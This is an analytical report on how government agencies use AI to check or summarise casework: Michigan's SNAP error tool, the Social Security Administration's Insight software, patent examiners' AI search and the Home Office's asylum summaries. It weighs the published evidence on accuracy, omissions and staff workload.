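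Michigan has a strong financial reason to use MiCARA. Under a 2025 federal law, most states with payment error rates of 6 percent or more will have to pay 5 to 15 percent of the cost of SNAP benefits. Michigan's rate rose from 9.53 percent in fiscal 2024 to 9.89 percent in fiscal 2025, and *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate* (McClallen, 2026) puts the possible cost to the state at $300 million. Fiscal 2025 ended before the reviews that officials have described, so the increase in the error rate is not evidence against MiCARA. The rate leaves out wrongful denials, so Michigan will not owe more if a mistaken flag leads a caseworker to turn away an eligible family.

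The only published results come from officials. David Knezek, the health department's chief operating officer, told state senators in March 2026 that the tool had made 17,500 reviews possible in three months. According to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026), he also said it had found more than $150,000 in potential payment errors in about 1,500 reviews. Blake attributes the $150,000 to all 17,500 reviews, which works out to about $9 per review rather than about $100. Both accounts describe only potential errors, and the state has not disclosed how often the tool flags a correct case.

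Knezek also said that the tool could target cases "most likely for fraud", which is a different and harder task. Most payment errors are unintentional, and Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) describes an application process full of confusion and accidental mistakes. Because fraud is rare, even a fairly accurate detector will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose 10 of 1,000 applicants commit fraud, and a tool catches 9 of them but also flags 5 percent of the honest applicants. It will flag about 50 honest people, so roughly 85 percent of its flags will be wrong. Michigan's earlier MiDAS system showed how much damage false accusations can do when nobody checks them, though MiCARA leaves the decision to staff.

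In July 2026, the ACLU of Michigan (2026), a civil liberties group, asked the department for its records on the tool and complained that there had been little public discussion of the decision to use it. The group's lawyer, Phil Mayer, wants evidence that the tool works, particularly on complicated applications and those from people whose first language isn't English. He also asked whether the state had obtained the necessary federal approval.

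Other states are buying similar software. Nevada has spent about $1 million on a system from the company SAS that gives each possible error a risk score. SAS reports that the system helped caseworkers identify $130,000 in monthly overpayments during its first two months. Nevada says the system has caused no wrongful denials or delays. West Virginia has bought the same product and expects it to be fully working by early 2027.

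## How well does software find errors in human disability decisions?

In 2017, the Social Security Administration (SSA) began using software called Insight to check administrative law judges' written disability decisions for errors. Most users find it helpful, but there is much less evidence that it makes decisions more accurate. The main independent source on Insight is a 2019 audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies*.

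### What Insight reads

Staff write hearing decisions from a template that puts the findings in the order of the disability test's steps. When a user runs Insight, it extracts the findings and reasons from the decision and retrieves data about the claimant from SSA's case systems, such as the date of birth and any earlier claims. It compares the two using written rules and learned models, and displays alerts about possible errors.

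Some alerts concern internal consistency, such as when a decision finds a severe hand impairment but then describes the claimant's abilities without limiting the use of their hands. Other alerts concern SSA policy. Insight can identify the finding on whether an impairment was severe and link to the relevant guidelines, and the user then decides whether the judge followed them. The software also calculates details such as the claimant's age at the start and end of the period in question, or the deadline for an appeal, accounting for weekends and federal holidays.

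Insight can detect a contradiction within a decision, but it can't detect that the judge misread a scan, because it does not read the medical records. Two judges could also reach opposite results on the same evidence and both write internally consistent decisions. The National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025), by a task force on AI in disability benefits, notes that judges' grant rates have ranged from 10 to 90 percent. The task force credits SSA with making judges more consistent, partly through data analysis, but says that variation remains.

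### Who sees the alerts

In a hearing office, the judge decides the case and instructs a decision writer, who can run Insight on the draft before SSA issues it. The writer or judge can then correct the draft or leave it unchanged.

In the appeals office, analysts run Insight on decisions that judges have already issued. Claimants have appealed most of these decisions, but the office also samples some that nobody appealed. The analyst considers Insight's alerts and recommends that an appeals judge affirm, modify, reverse or send back the decision. Users can dismiss any alert.

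By the end of 2018, SSA required decision writers to use Insight on fully favourable decisions, which grant everything the claimant asked for. Appeals staff could choose whether to use it. At that time, it did not handle partially favourable decisions or dismissals.

### Better results among people who chose to use it

The appeals office studied about 50,000 cases from the first five months after all its analysts got access to Insight. Analysts used it 55 to 60 percent of the time. They recorded an average of 0.9 errors per case with it and 0.7 without it. Appeals judges and other senior staff sent back 12.6 percent of the Insight users' cases because of quality problems, compared with 21.5 percent of the non-users' cases. The office also reported that users took 4.7 fewer days per case.

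These differences are large, but they come from comparing people who chose to use the tool with people who didn't. More careful analysts may have been keener to try it. The cases may have differed too, since Insight could not process dismissals or partially favourable decisions.

The higher error count could mean that analysts found more real errors or that they accepted false alerts. The lower return rate is some evidence against the second explanation, because senior staff should have sent back more of the users' work if it contained many false errors. But the senior staff also used Insight about a quarter of the time. An analyst and a judge who see the same alerts are more likely to agree, including when both overlook an error that the software missed.

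SSA could have settled much of this by turning Insight off in a random share of cases. A comparison of randomly selected cases at the Board of Veterans' Appeals showed that years of human quality review had no measurable effect on appeals or remands.

### False alerts and missed errors

A second study in the appeals office examined two of Insight's roughly 30 quality checks and found that more than 86 percent of their alerts were correct. This is good performance for a tool whose alerts only prompt someone to take another look.

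But precision depends on how common the error is. If a share $p$ of decisions contain a certain error, and the software flags a share $s$ of those decisions and a share $f$ of the others, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)}.$$

Suppose a check catches 80 percent of the errors and wrongly flags 3 percent of the sound decisions. If 20 percent of decisions contain the error, 87 percent of the alerts will be correct. If 5 percent contain it, 58 percent of the same check's alerts will be correct. The result from the appeals office therefore may not apply to drafts in hearing offices, where a given error may be more or less common.

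Precision also doesn't measure missed errors. A tool that raised a single correct alert in 50,000 cases would have perfect precision. The auditors reported no estimate of the share of errors that Insight catches. SSA would need that figure before letting staff treat a decision without alerts as sound. One user told the auditors that Insight had found none of the several legal errors in one decision.

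The auditors also surveyed 633 employees with access to Insight. Of the 302 who replied, 274 had used it. Among these users, 80 percent considered the possible errors it described to be accurate, and 74 percent found the alerts useful. In written comments, 71 users complained of inaccurate information or alerts that needed improvement, and 49 said that the alerts were not material to their review, which can make even a correct alert a waste of time.

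SSA's policy office, which is responsible for keeping disability policy consistent, had not reviewed Insight's alerts. Experts in the appeals office assembled the policy links, other teams in that office validated them, and the office then measured the tool's precision. If the whole office misunderstood a policy, Insight could repeat the mistake and still receive a high precision score.

### Slower for writers, with an unknown effect on remands

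Insight seemed to save time for people who review decisions, but not for people who write them.

| Effect on time per case, according to users | Appeals office (204 users) | Hearing offices (70 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Faster | 37% | 10% |
| No change | 32% | 46% |
| Slower | 7% | 23% |
| Other answer | 24% | 21% |

A likely reason, according to one user, is that most of the feedback came after the draft was complete, so acting on it meant rewriting part of the decision. An analyst in the appeals office, by contrast, only has to note the error and make a recommendation.

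The extra writing time could be worthwhile if the appeals office sent back fewer cases, which was SSA's stated goal for Insight in hearing offices. But SSA recorded only how often staff ran the tool (6,636 times from April to August 2018) and which alerts it raised. It did not compare the quality of drafts written with and without Insight or track the tool's effect on remands, so the auditors could not determine whether Insight had improved drafts or reduced remands.

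Even with better records, SSA would probably not have seen a large effect. The hearing offices first used Insight on fully favourable decisions, which claimants have little reason to appeal. The appeals office randomly checked some of these decisions before SSA paid the claimants, but only 1.6 percent of them in fiscal 2014 and 2015. SSA planned to require Insight for unfavourable decisions too, where it would be much more likely to prevent remands. In February 2019, the agency told the auditors that Insight could not guarantee fewer remands because many other factors affect them.

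SSA had spent more than $3.4 million on Insight by then. The agency agreed to develop measures of whether the tool was meeting its goals, to decide whether to require appeals analysts to use it, and to have the policy office review its alerts.

Glaze and colleagues describe later results more favourably. They report that internal studies linked Insight to writers fixing more problems in drafts and analysts recognising more on appeal. They conclude that Insight's release "has proven" that AI working with staff can greatly outperform staff alone. That conclusion is too strong, because they acknowledge that formal evaluations of Insight's effect on accuracy and remands have been limited. Two of the four also had a stake in the project. Kurt Glaze created Insight, and Gerald Ray helped run the appeals office and led many of its data projects.

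In a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee, Senators Ron Wyden and Mike Crapo asked SSA what metrics it uses to judge Insight and when it would stop using the tool. SSA does not appear to have published a comparison of remand rates with and without Insight.

### The lawyers who built it

Insight depended on data that SSA had started collecting long before anyone proposed the tool. In the mid-2000s, the appeals office replaced free-form notes with an electronic questionnaire that led analysts through the possible decisions and stored their answers. Insight's developers could later search SSA's case systems for past decisions of a particular kind and have legal experts label them as training examples. The decisions also followed a fixed template, which made it easier for the software to locate each finding.

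Glaze was an SSA lawyer with an interest in computer science when he proposed Insight in 2015. The appeals office could hire only lawyers, so it looked for ones with a background in statistics, econometrics or computer science. These lawyers decided cases while working on data projects. They could judge whether an alert would be useful to an analyst and build a prototype themselves, without explaining disability law to a contractor.

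Management turned down the appeals office's early requests for more staff, so the office stopped asking for resources and did not publicise its work, an approach Glaze and colleagues call "stealth innovation". It set productivity targets, cut the time new staff needed to become fully productive from 18 months to five, and used some of the time it saved for data analysis. Completed cases per staff member rose from 94 in fiscal 2009 to 161 in fiscal 2017. Because this is a before-and-after comparison, it can't separate the effect of data analysis from that of the targets or better training.

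Job descriptions and union agreements also restricted what employees could work on, and a lawyer who became a good programmer had no clear route to promotion. Some people worried that Insight would slow casework. A voluntary pilot in 2017, in which 46 analysts tried it on 660 decisions, helped overcome this concern and win more funding. But working quietly may be part of the reason that the policy office had not reviewed the alerts two years later.

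### Faster grants, similar cases and long medical files

SSA has other tools that help with disability claims but do not check the final decision. Quick Disability Determinations uses a predictive model to find new applications that are likely to succeed, so staff can review them sooner. The model does not deny claims. If it misses a strong application, the claimant loses the chance of a faster decision but still gets an ordinary review. Its errors are therefore much less harmful than those of a model that selects people for fraud investigations.

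In its experiment with grouping similar cases, the appeals office used data from the same electronic questionnaire as Insight. SSA had interpreted federal law as forbidding specialised units for particular types of case, so the office changed only the order of the work. Grouping appeared to save time, but the evidence is weak because Glaze and colleagues describe no comparison group. The task force reports that SSA also uses algorithms to group cases for its administrative law judges.

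IMAGEN (Intelligent Medical Language Analysis Generation) processes the medical evidence that Insight does not. It organises a claimant's records and highlights key evidence for state disability examiners. Some examiners use it for initial claims, reconsiderations and reviews of people already receiving benefits. A claimant's records can exceed 1,000 pages, and the task force cites one study's estimate that half of the evidence repeats reports from earlier visits. An examiner who relies on the highlights could miss something important that IMAGEN left out, as happened with blood pressure readings at VA.

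In *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing*, the government's Technology Modernization Fund lists a $1.98 million investment in IMAGEN and SSA's National Case Processing System. The project began in October 2024 and is still active. One of its aims is to flag possible problems in the reasons for a decision, much as Insight does.

### When AI writes the medical evidence

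AI helps write a growing share of the records in these files. An AI scribe records a conversation between a doctor and a patient and drafts a clinical note, which the doctor is supposed to check. About two-thirds of hospitals that use Epic, a major brand of medical records software, have such scribes, according to slides by Vincent Liu of Kaiser Permanente published with those of Kawamoto (2026), *Technical Capabilities and Considerations for the Use of AI for SSA Disability*.

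Both men spoke at a workshop that SSA sponsored in April 2026. According to the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Medical Record in the Context of Social Security* (2026), the agency wanted to learn how to identify records that AI had created or altered, what AI might leave out of them, and how people might use AI to commit disability fraud. An administrator from Iowa's disability office was due to describe adjudicators' experiences with such records.

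A small change in wording could greatly affect a claim. According to SSA's slides for the National Academies workshop, a claimant must establish an impairment with objective medical evidence, meaning clinical signs or laboratory findings. The claimant's description of their symptoms is not enough. If a patient says they can't raise their arm above the shoulder, and the scribe records this as limited movement found on examination, the record will present a symptom as a clinical sign unless the doctor notices the error. The scribe may also leave out the result of an arm test if the doctor doesn't say it aloud, which could hurt a claimant with a real impairment.

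Neither of SSA's tools is designed to check a medical note against what happened in the examination room. IMAGEN would organise a mistaken note with the rest of the file. If the judge then relied on it, Insight would be checking a decision whose findings were consistent with one another. Later notes might repeat the mistake, and an adjudicator could take the repetition for independent confirmation.

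Liu suggested labelling records by risk. A low-risk note would be labelled only as AI-assisted, a moderate-risk note would also name the tool, and a high-risk note would include a record of how a person had reviewed and edited it. That record would be the most useful to an adjudicator, because a simple label doesn't show whether the doctor checked the draft. But if two-thirds of hospitals use AI scribes, adjudicators can't treat AI assistance alone as a reason to distrust a record.

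Kawamoto, a physician and informatics researcher at the University of Utah, was more optimistic about the technology. He said newer models had greatly reduced many of the problems of earlier ones, including fabricated statements. He also warned that having AI process years of patient data to document a disability claim can be expensive. One way he listed to save money was to do less double-checking.

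### Fewer staff to read the alerts

SSA cut more than 7,100 jobs in 2025, over 13 percent of its workforce, according to PureSource News. Error-checking software doesn't simply replace these people, because someone has to read each alert, compare it with the file and rewrite the decision if necessary. Staff under more pressure may dismiss alerts without checking them or accept them too readily.

The National Academy of Social Insurance announced its task force's report with a warning that SSA should not cut staff and expect AI to fill the gap before safeguards are in place. The task force recommended that SSA prioritize human decision-making, reduce bias, improve fairness, and never use AI to limit claimants' rights. It also called for internal and external oversight, stronger purchasing rules, privacy protections, continuous monitoring, and tools that independent researchers can evaluate.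 Independent evaluation would address the largest gap in the evidence on Insight, which comes mainly from SSA's own studies.

The Social Security Administration is looking for more uses of AI. In August 2026, its *Request for Information (RFI)* (2026) invited advice on AI agents, governance, and recruiting people with AI skills. The agency's experience with Insight suggests that it should also look for such people among its own lawyers and give them a career path.

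The Administrative Conference of the United States recommends that agencies use data analysis and machine learning for quality assurance in adjudication. Ray and Daniel Ho, another of Glaze's co-authors, consulted on this recommendation, so it is not an independent endorsement of SSA's approach. Martin and colleagues, who include Ho, cite it to argue that agencies should keep evaluating AI tools after adopting them. For Insight, that would mean having people read a random sample of decisions where it raised no alerts.

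## How do patent examiners use AI search, and does it improve examination?

Patent examiners use AI mainly to search for older documents that could show an invention isn't new. They had run more than 1.3 million AI searches by September 2023, but GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2025) found that the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) had not assessed whether the tools led them to better documents. This is harder to assess than the accuracy of an alert from Social Security's Insight software, which an analyst can check against the decision on the screen. A document that a search missed could be anywhere among more than 12 million US patents, foreign patents and the technical literature.

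### Why a missed document leads to a bad patent

A patent generally lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention for up to 20 years. The invention has to be new, and it can't be an obvious extension of what came before. To test this, the examiner searches the prior art (earlier patents, patent applications and publications such as journal articles) and compares it with the application's claims, which define what the patent would cover. Examiners get an average of 20 hours per application, and GAO reports that the search can take about half of that time.

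One old document that describes the same invention is enough to reject a claim, but a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that no such document exists. Suppose that a share $p$ of applications should fail because of some existing document, and that the examiner finds the document with probability $r$. If the examiner grants all the other applications, the share of granted patents that are invalid is

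$$b = \frac{p(1-r)}{1-pr}.$$

If 40 percent of patent applications should be rejected because of an earlier document, and examiners find that document 80 percent of the time, about 12 percent of granted patents will be invalid. If examiners find it 90 percent of the time, about 6 percent will be invalid. A modest improvement in search could therefore prevent many invalid patents.

The cost of a bad patent falls mostly on other businesses, which may have to fight an expensive lawsuit or pay to use technology that nobody should own. The applicant has no reason to appeal. Competitors can challenge a patent before USPTO's Patent Trial and Appeal Board or in court, but they challenge only a small number. One study that GAO cites found that courts invalidated about 40 percent of the patents challenged there. USPTO points out that weak patents may be more likely to end up in court, because accused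 infringers often license the strong ones.

USPTO's own reviews show much better results. In fiscal 2023, compliance with each of the four main legal requirements ranged from 92 to 98 percent, but only 84 percent of patents met all four.

### Similarity Search

In an ordinary search, the examiner chooses keywords and technical categories. Similarity Search, which USPTO introduced in September 2022, instead uses the text of the application as the query and returns a ranked list of similar documents. Examiners can emphasise parts of the application to refine the results, and they can run the search again when the applicant amends the text. They decide whether to use the results, and they still have the other search tools. A related feature, "More Like This", recommends documents similar to one the examiner has already found.

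A common way to build such a tool is to turn each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents its content. The software then ranks each document $d$ by how closely its vector points in the same direction as the application's vector $a$:

$$\text{similarity}(a,d) = \frac{a \cdot d}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. The formula does not account for which feature of the invention is supposed to be new. If an application for a bicycle with an unusual brake mostly discusses bicycles, the top results could be bicycles with ordinary brakes. An examiner who emphasises the passage about the brake will probably get a more useful list.

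A search that compares the full text could find patents that a search by category would miss. Examiners complain that USPTO's classification system often sends applications to people without the right expertise. If a misclassified application becomes a patent, later examiners have trouble finding it because it sits in the wrong category.

Examiners are free to ignore search results, which protects applicants from irrelevant ones because an examiner can read a document and see that it doesn't apply. Human review protects much less against what the software left out, as with VA's summary sheets.

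### Many searches, little evidence about the results

The USPTO tracked how many times a day examiners used the AI features and how much data they requested. These figures measure use, not accuracy, and heavy use can mean the search is working poorly. For example, an examiner whose first search returns nothing useful may adjust it and try three more times, which counts as four queries.

GAO reported that in USPTO's surveys from fiscal 2023, examiners said the available AI tools prolonged examination and were "not yet useful". In a 2024 survey, 46 percent were dissatisfied with their prior art search tools, but that question covered all the search tools, not only the AI features. Several of the complaints GAO heard were about buttons that stopped working and a system that crashed. The tools may have improved since then.

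Use of AI at the patent office has grown. *USPTO has over 20 AI capabilities with more coming, CIO says* (Will, 2026) reports that the office's language model, Scout, has more than 7,000 daily and weekly users, and that another tool has summarised over 100,000 applications for examiners. Deborah Stephens, the chief information officer, said the office was "looking at adoption metrics and usage all the time" and would make sure its AI was sound before releasing it. But the published numbers only measure adoption, and don't show how many summaries left out the feature that would have made an old patent relevant.

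The USPTO has already tried a method that could fill this gap. In a now-closed pilot, quality specialists took randomly selected cases, did their own prior art searches, and evaluated the examiners' search strategies. The office could randomly assign some examiners to work without Similarity Search, then have specialists repeat the searches in both groups without knowing which examiners had the tool. The specialists would miss some documents, but they would have no reason to miss more in one group than in the other.

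### When the application's wording hides the prior art

The software's main input comes from the applicant, who wants a patent. In *Machine Learning and Human Capital Complementarities*, Choudhury, Starr and Agarwal (2020) used observational data and an experiment on patent examination to study the effects of incomplete input, which they note may result from strategic behaviour. With incomplete input, machine learning was biased towards prior art whose text resembled the application's claims. Users with subject expertise could reduce this bias, because finding the most relevant document took knowledge that wasn't in the text.

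A patent application might claim "an elongate flexible member with a plurality of projections and a receiving portion permitting movement in one direction", which an engineer would recognise as a cable tie. The most relevant older patent might describe a toothed strap for bundling wires. A search that matches words will probably miss it because it shares almost no words with the claim. The study by Choudhury and colleagues predates Similarity Search, and newer models are much better at matching different phrases that describe the same thing.

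A better model helps less when the claim lacks the information the search needs. If the first version of the claim describes only "a device for holding several objects together", the best matches could include clamps, boxes and adhesive tape. The applicant might later narrow the claim to a strap with a one-way lock, but the first search gave the examiner little reason to look at straps.

Examiners say that something like this happens regularly. In a 2023 survey quoted by GAO, they described applicants whose first claims are broad enough to "obscure the purported invention" and who rewrite them heavily after the first rejection. The examiners believed these applicants wanted to force the office to grant the patent. USPTO officials acknowledged the practice but said that applicants may not know when they first file whether the invention will sell, so they spend less on drafting and invest in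 better claims later. Such broad first claims will cause the same trouble for the search whatever the applicant's motive.

Applicants can't hide everything, because the law requires them to describe the invention clearly and thoroughly. The description gives a full-text search more text to use than the claims alone. But it may run to many pages and cover dozens of features, so the examiner still has to know which ones to emphasise.

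Examiners can easily rerun Similarity Search after an amendment, but finding time to read the results is harder. USPTO measures examiners' output in units called counts. A first office action (the letter explaining the examiner's initial decision) earns 1.25 counts, while a later one earns at most 0.5. One examiner told GAO that applicants "rewrite the entire claim set" at this stage, when there are only four hours for a final rejection. An AI tool could be especially valuable here if it quickly found the one document that mattered, but a long list of possibilities would add to the reading.

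Applicants can also bury a relevant document among irrelevant ones. They have to disclose earlier patents relevant to their invention, and examiners say that some submit far more than anyone has time to read. Officials suggested that these applicants may be afraid of appearing to conceal something. In 2024, USPTO had a group of examiners decide whether an invention was patentable before reading the applicant's list. In preliminary results, about 93 percent of the examiners did not change their first office action after reading the list. That suggests the lists usually add little, though an examiner who skipped them would occasionally miss something important.

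### ASAP!: ten documents before the examination

In October 2025, USPTO began testing AI search for applicants as well as examiners. Under the Artificial Intelligence Search Automated Pilot (ASAP!), an applicant files a petition and pays a fee, and the office sends back a ranked list of up to ten documents before an examiner starts work. According to USPTO, the system uses the application's description, claims, abstract and technical classification. A wrong classification could therefore skew this search too.

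The applicant can respond by narrowing the claims, gathering evidence in their favour, asking the office to defer the examination, or abandoning the application and seeking a refund of certain fees. John Squires, the USPTO's director, said the aim was to help ensure that patents are "born strong". An inventor who discovers in the first few weeks that a 2009 patent covers their main idea could save themselves and the examiner a round of rejection and amendment.

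A list of ten documents will sometimes omit the one that matters, and the applicant may then revise the application to avoid the wrong ones. If the search for the cable tie application returns ten patents on clamps, the applicant could add a sentence distinguishing the invention from clamps. The claim would look stronger against the list but would be no more original. The examiner needs to search again and shouldn't treat the amended claim as already tested.

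USPTO said it would use the pilot to assess outcomes, find out whether it could produce the notices at scale and plan further pilots. It does not appear to have published evidence on whether the notices lead to better patents. As with Insight, simply comparing participants with non-participants wouldn't answer that question, because the applicants chose to take part.

In a cheaper test, the office could run the system on a random sample of ordinary applications without showing anyone the results, then count how often the system's ten documents included the ones that examiners eventually used to reject claims. Examiners also miss documents, so specialists would need to check whether any of the system's other suggestions were better. USPTO has not routinely done good evaluations. GAO examined 14 pilot programs that predated ASAP! and found that USPTO did not evaluate the outcomes of seven to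 inform decisions about expanding them.

### Output before quality

Even a very good search tool might not lead to better patents, because examiners have stronger reasons to finish applications than to search thoroughly. In GAO focus groups, nearly 50 randomly selected examiners said they put output before quality. They can earn bonuses for output and timeliness but not for quality. If AI saves an examiner two hours, starting the next application would probably help their career more than searching further.

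The office does grade examiners on quality, and since 2021 quality has counted as much as output in their appraisals. But the grade is a poor measure. Supervisors review at least two pieces of work per examiner each quarter, or about 6 percent of office actions. For more senior examiners, the error rate is

$$\text{error rate} = \frac{\text{reviews that found a clear error}}{\text{all office actions issued}}.$$

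The denominator of an examiner's error rate includes all the work that nobody reviewed. An examiner who issues 133 office actions a year and has eight reviewed will get an error rate of 6 percent if all eight contain clear errors. Dividing by the number of reviews would give 100 percent. GAO found that examiners can get a passing rating for quality even when every reviewed piece of work is flawed. Supervisors don't have to choose work for review at random, and they can leave some errors out of the rating.

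In 2019, USPTO increased the average time it gives examiners by about 9 percent. It reports that the number of office actions failing the legal requirements fell from 2,708 in fiscal 2020 to 1,984 in fiscal 2023. This is encouraging, but GAO found that the office had not rigorously evaluated the effect of the extra time, and other changes, such as the new appraisals, happened during the same years. Officials argued that additional time brings diminishing returns and that surveys show applicants are satisfied with quality. But applicants benefit from patents that USPTO should have refused, so their satisfaction is not good evidence of how well the office avoids granting them.

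The office agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, including one to set clear goals for its quality initiatives and collect the data needed to evaluate them. The office described the balance between quality, time and cost as a "well-documented challenge", according to Bloomberg Government's *Patent Office Focuses on Backlog as GAO Flags Quality Issues* (2025). As of November 2025, GAO still listed all eight recommendations as open.

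### Fewer unexamined applications and plans for AI agents

Pressure on examiners has since increased. GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, from November 2026, describes an effort to reduce the backlog of unexamined applications from 838,000 in January 2025 to under 599,000. USPTO now requires examiners to review more applications, and it has cut their training and expanded the use of AI search. By August 2026 the backlog had fallen to about 756,000.

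USPTO had announced in April that it was reducing the backlog "while improving quality". But examiners and others who spoke to GAO warned that heavier workloads and less training could reduce the quality of examination and keep driving people to leave. The examiners' union and former officials also questioned whether USPTO could sustain the effort. The share of examiners leaving each year rose from 2.9 percent in fiscal 2020 to 7.6 percent in fiscal 2025. GAO calculated that unless fewer examiners leave, the office is unlikely to reach its goal before 2031.

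The average wait for a final decision grew by 11 percent between January 2025 and August 2026. The backlog figure covers only applications awaiting a first decision, so it can fall while applications accumulate at later stages. Because workloads, training and AI use all changed at the same time, neither the smaller backlog nor the longer wait is good evidence of the AI tools' effect.

The loss of training and experienced staff matters especially for AI search, because subject expertise compensated for the software's bias towards similar wording in the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues. An examiner who has never worked with fasteners, for example, is less likely to notice that search results listing clamps leave out cable ties.

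USPTO plans to automate more of the process. In October 2026, Barry Schindler, the acting commissioner for patents, said that giving examiners AI agents could shorten review to one year, partly because examiners could "pick up the phone and have conversations" (Graham 2026, *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*). Talking to the inventor is a good way to find out what an obscure claim covers, so this could help with the problem of incomplete input, provided that examiners are allowed to spend the time they save on conversations instead of additional applications.

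Will reports that the office is also considering AI that drafts office actions. Stephens said the philosophy behind its tools is that "the examiner leads". With Similarity Search, examiners at least decide what to emphasise and which documents to read. If software searches, selects the documents and drafts the reasons, an examiner could receive a persuasive explanation of why an invention is new, based on a search that missed the document proving it is not.

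## What have asylum offices and drug regulators found when AI summarises the file?

As with a patent search, the reader of a summary can't see what is missing. Suppose an asylum seeker tells British officials that police arrested her at two protests and released her both times. On page 34 of the interview transcript, she adds that officers came to her parents' house after she fled and asked for her by name. A summary that mentions only the arrests contains no false statement, but it omits the best evidence that she is still in danger.

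A caseworker who doubts a statement in a summary can check it against the transcript, but has to read the whole transcript to find an omission. VA's summary sheets for blood pressure claims also had omissions.

### The Home Office pilots

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, decides asylum claims. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a language model to condense interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. A second tool, Asylum Policy Search, finds and summarises the government's notes on conditions in claimants' home countries. Caseworkers are supposed to open the full note before relying on the summary.

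The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers pilots from May to December 2024. Each pilot compared caseworkers who had an AI tool with others who didn't, and both groups logged their own cases.

| | Case summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 in a second phase | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
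| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses used | 26 | 39 |
| Respondents who would keep using it | 65% | 54% |

The 23 minutes saved were 32 percent of the review time, so reviewing a transcript took roughly 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. The Home Office chose offices that were available and does not say it assigned caseworkers at random, so the faster group may have been more experienced. The policy search result is somewhat more reliable because the claims in both groups involved a similar mix of nationalities and reasons for seeking asylum.

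In the survey on case summaries, 77 percent of users said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42 percent said it gave them the right amount of information, and 23 percent were not fully confident in the summaries. For policy search, 79 percent were confident that the tool represented the country notes accurately. Confidence is weak evidence about omissions, because a caseworker who never learns of the visit to the parents' house has no reason to distrust a summary that leaves it out.

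### Specialists removed the bad summaries first

Technical specialists checked every summary before caseworkers saw it and removed the 9 percent that were inaccurate or incomplete. Caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. The pilot found that decisions were of similar quality with and without the tool, but it tested only summaries that had passed this check. An agency that kept the check would also have to subtract the specialists' time from the 23 minutes saved.

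To measure decision quality, staff reviewed a sample of decisions using Calibre, the Home Office's quality review system. The evaluation doesn't give the size of the sample, but reviewing every case in the pilot would still not have been enough to detect a modest increase in wrong decisions. Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of asylum casework*, gives Calibre results for the year that included the pilots, when reviewers judged about 7 percent of decisions to be wrong. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 7 to 10 percent, each group would need about

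$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.07 \times 0.93 + 0.10 \times 0.90)}{(0.10-0.07)^2} \approx 1{,}350$$

decisions. The comparison group for case summaries logged 95.

Calibre's scores are also uncertain. John Tuckett, the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, found that 54 percent of decisions in the year to October 2025 were satisfactory, while the Home Office's analysis put the figure at 62 percent. His team could not reconcile the two. Senior caseworkers who checked technical specialists' work on decisions in the year of the pilots found it satisfactory in only 28 percent of checks. Specialists with the same job title had screened the pilot's summaries, so they may have missed some bad ones.

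### What live checks have found

The Home Office had given all its asylum caseworkers an AI tool for searching policy by July 2025, and it added one that summarises cases in April 2026. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, reports that both tools run on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The organisation wants the Home Office to suspend the tools.

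In the inspector's survey of 252 caseworkers in mid-2025, 38 percent had used policy search. Among those who gave an opinion on the AI tools they had used, 52 percent agreed that the tools were accurate and relevant, and 15 percent disagreed. On productivity, 40 percent were positive and 28 percent were negative. Tuckett reported that policy search varied in effectiveness and reliability. His inspectors also found that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in decision letters and interviews.

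*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) gives more recent figures from freedom of information releases. Home Office specialists had checked 203 live summaries, of which 139 passed and 45 (22 percent) failed; the other 19 are unexplained. Specialists then gave 56 failed or flagged summaries a second review, and 30 failed. If all 56 came from the original 203 and the second review was final, the failure rate would be about 15 percent.

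Both rates are higher than the pilot's 9 percent, but the specialists may have applied different criteria, and the Home Office may not have chosen the 203 at random. In the pilot, specialists removed bad summaries before anyone used them, whereas caseworkers now receive most summaries unchecked.

Open Rights Group objects that specialists checked just 0.3 percent of the summaries. That figure seems to be based on an estimate of about 70,000 summaries in four months, and the Home Office has not disclosed the number. The percentage matters less than the number checked, since a random sample of 203 summaries would estimate the failure rate to within about six percentage points.

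A bigger problem is how specialists mark the summaries. Their form has five criteria, including relevance, which asks whether the summary left out the most important facts. But a summary fails only if it isn't useful for getting oriented in the case or if it scores 2 or lower for factual consistency. Illingworth concludes that a poor relevance score can't make a summary fail. A specialist could still fail a summary with a large gap by judging it useless. But an accurate account of the two protests would orient the caseworker well, so it could pass even if it left out the visit to the parents' house.

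Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) argues that the policy search tool summarises documents that are already summaries. A fact can therefore be lost when an official writes the country note or when the model condenses it, and opening the note would reveal only what the model left out.

### Do caseworkers still read the transcript?

Ministers say that caseworkers must still read all the evidence. Illingworth points out that the 23 minutes were time spent reviewing transcripts, and argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the transcript. A more innocent explanation is that people read faster when they already know the outline. Users described the summary as a refresher. In the inspector's survey, 73 percent of caseworkers said they always or often used the "interview-decide" model, in which the person who conducts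 the interview also decides the claim. Someone who heard the account in person is more likely to notice if the summary leaves part of it out.

The pilot can't show which explanation is right, because the Home Office did not report how much of each transcript people read. Workload gives caseworkers a reason to skim. In the survey, 84 percent said senior managers prioritised quantity of output over quality, and the Home Office raised productivity targets in July 2025.

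The designers also left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot simple, and some users said this limited the time they saved. References would make false statements easier to catch, but not omissions, because omitted material would have no reference.

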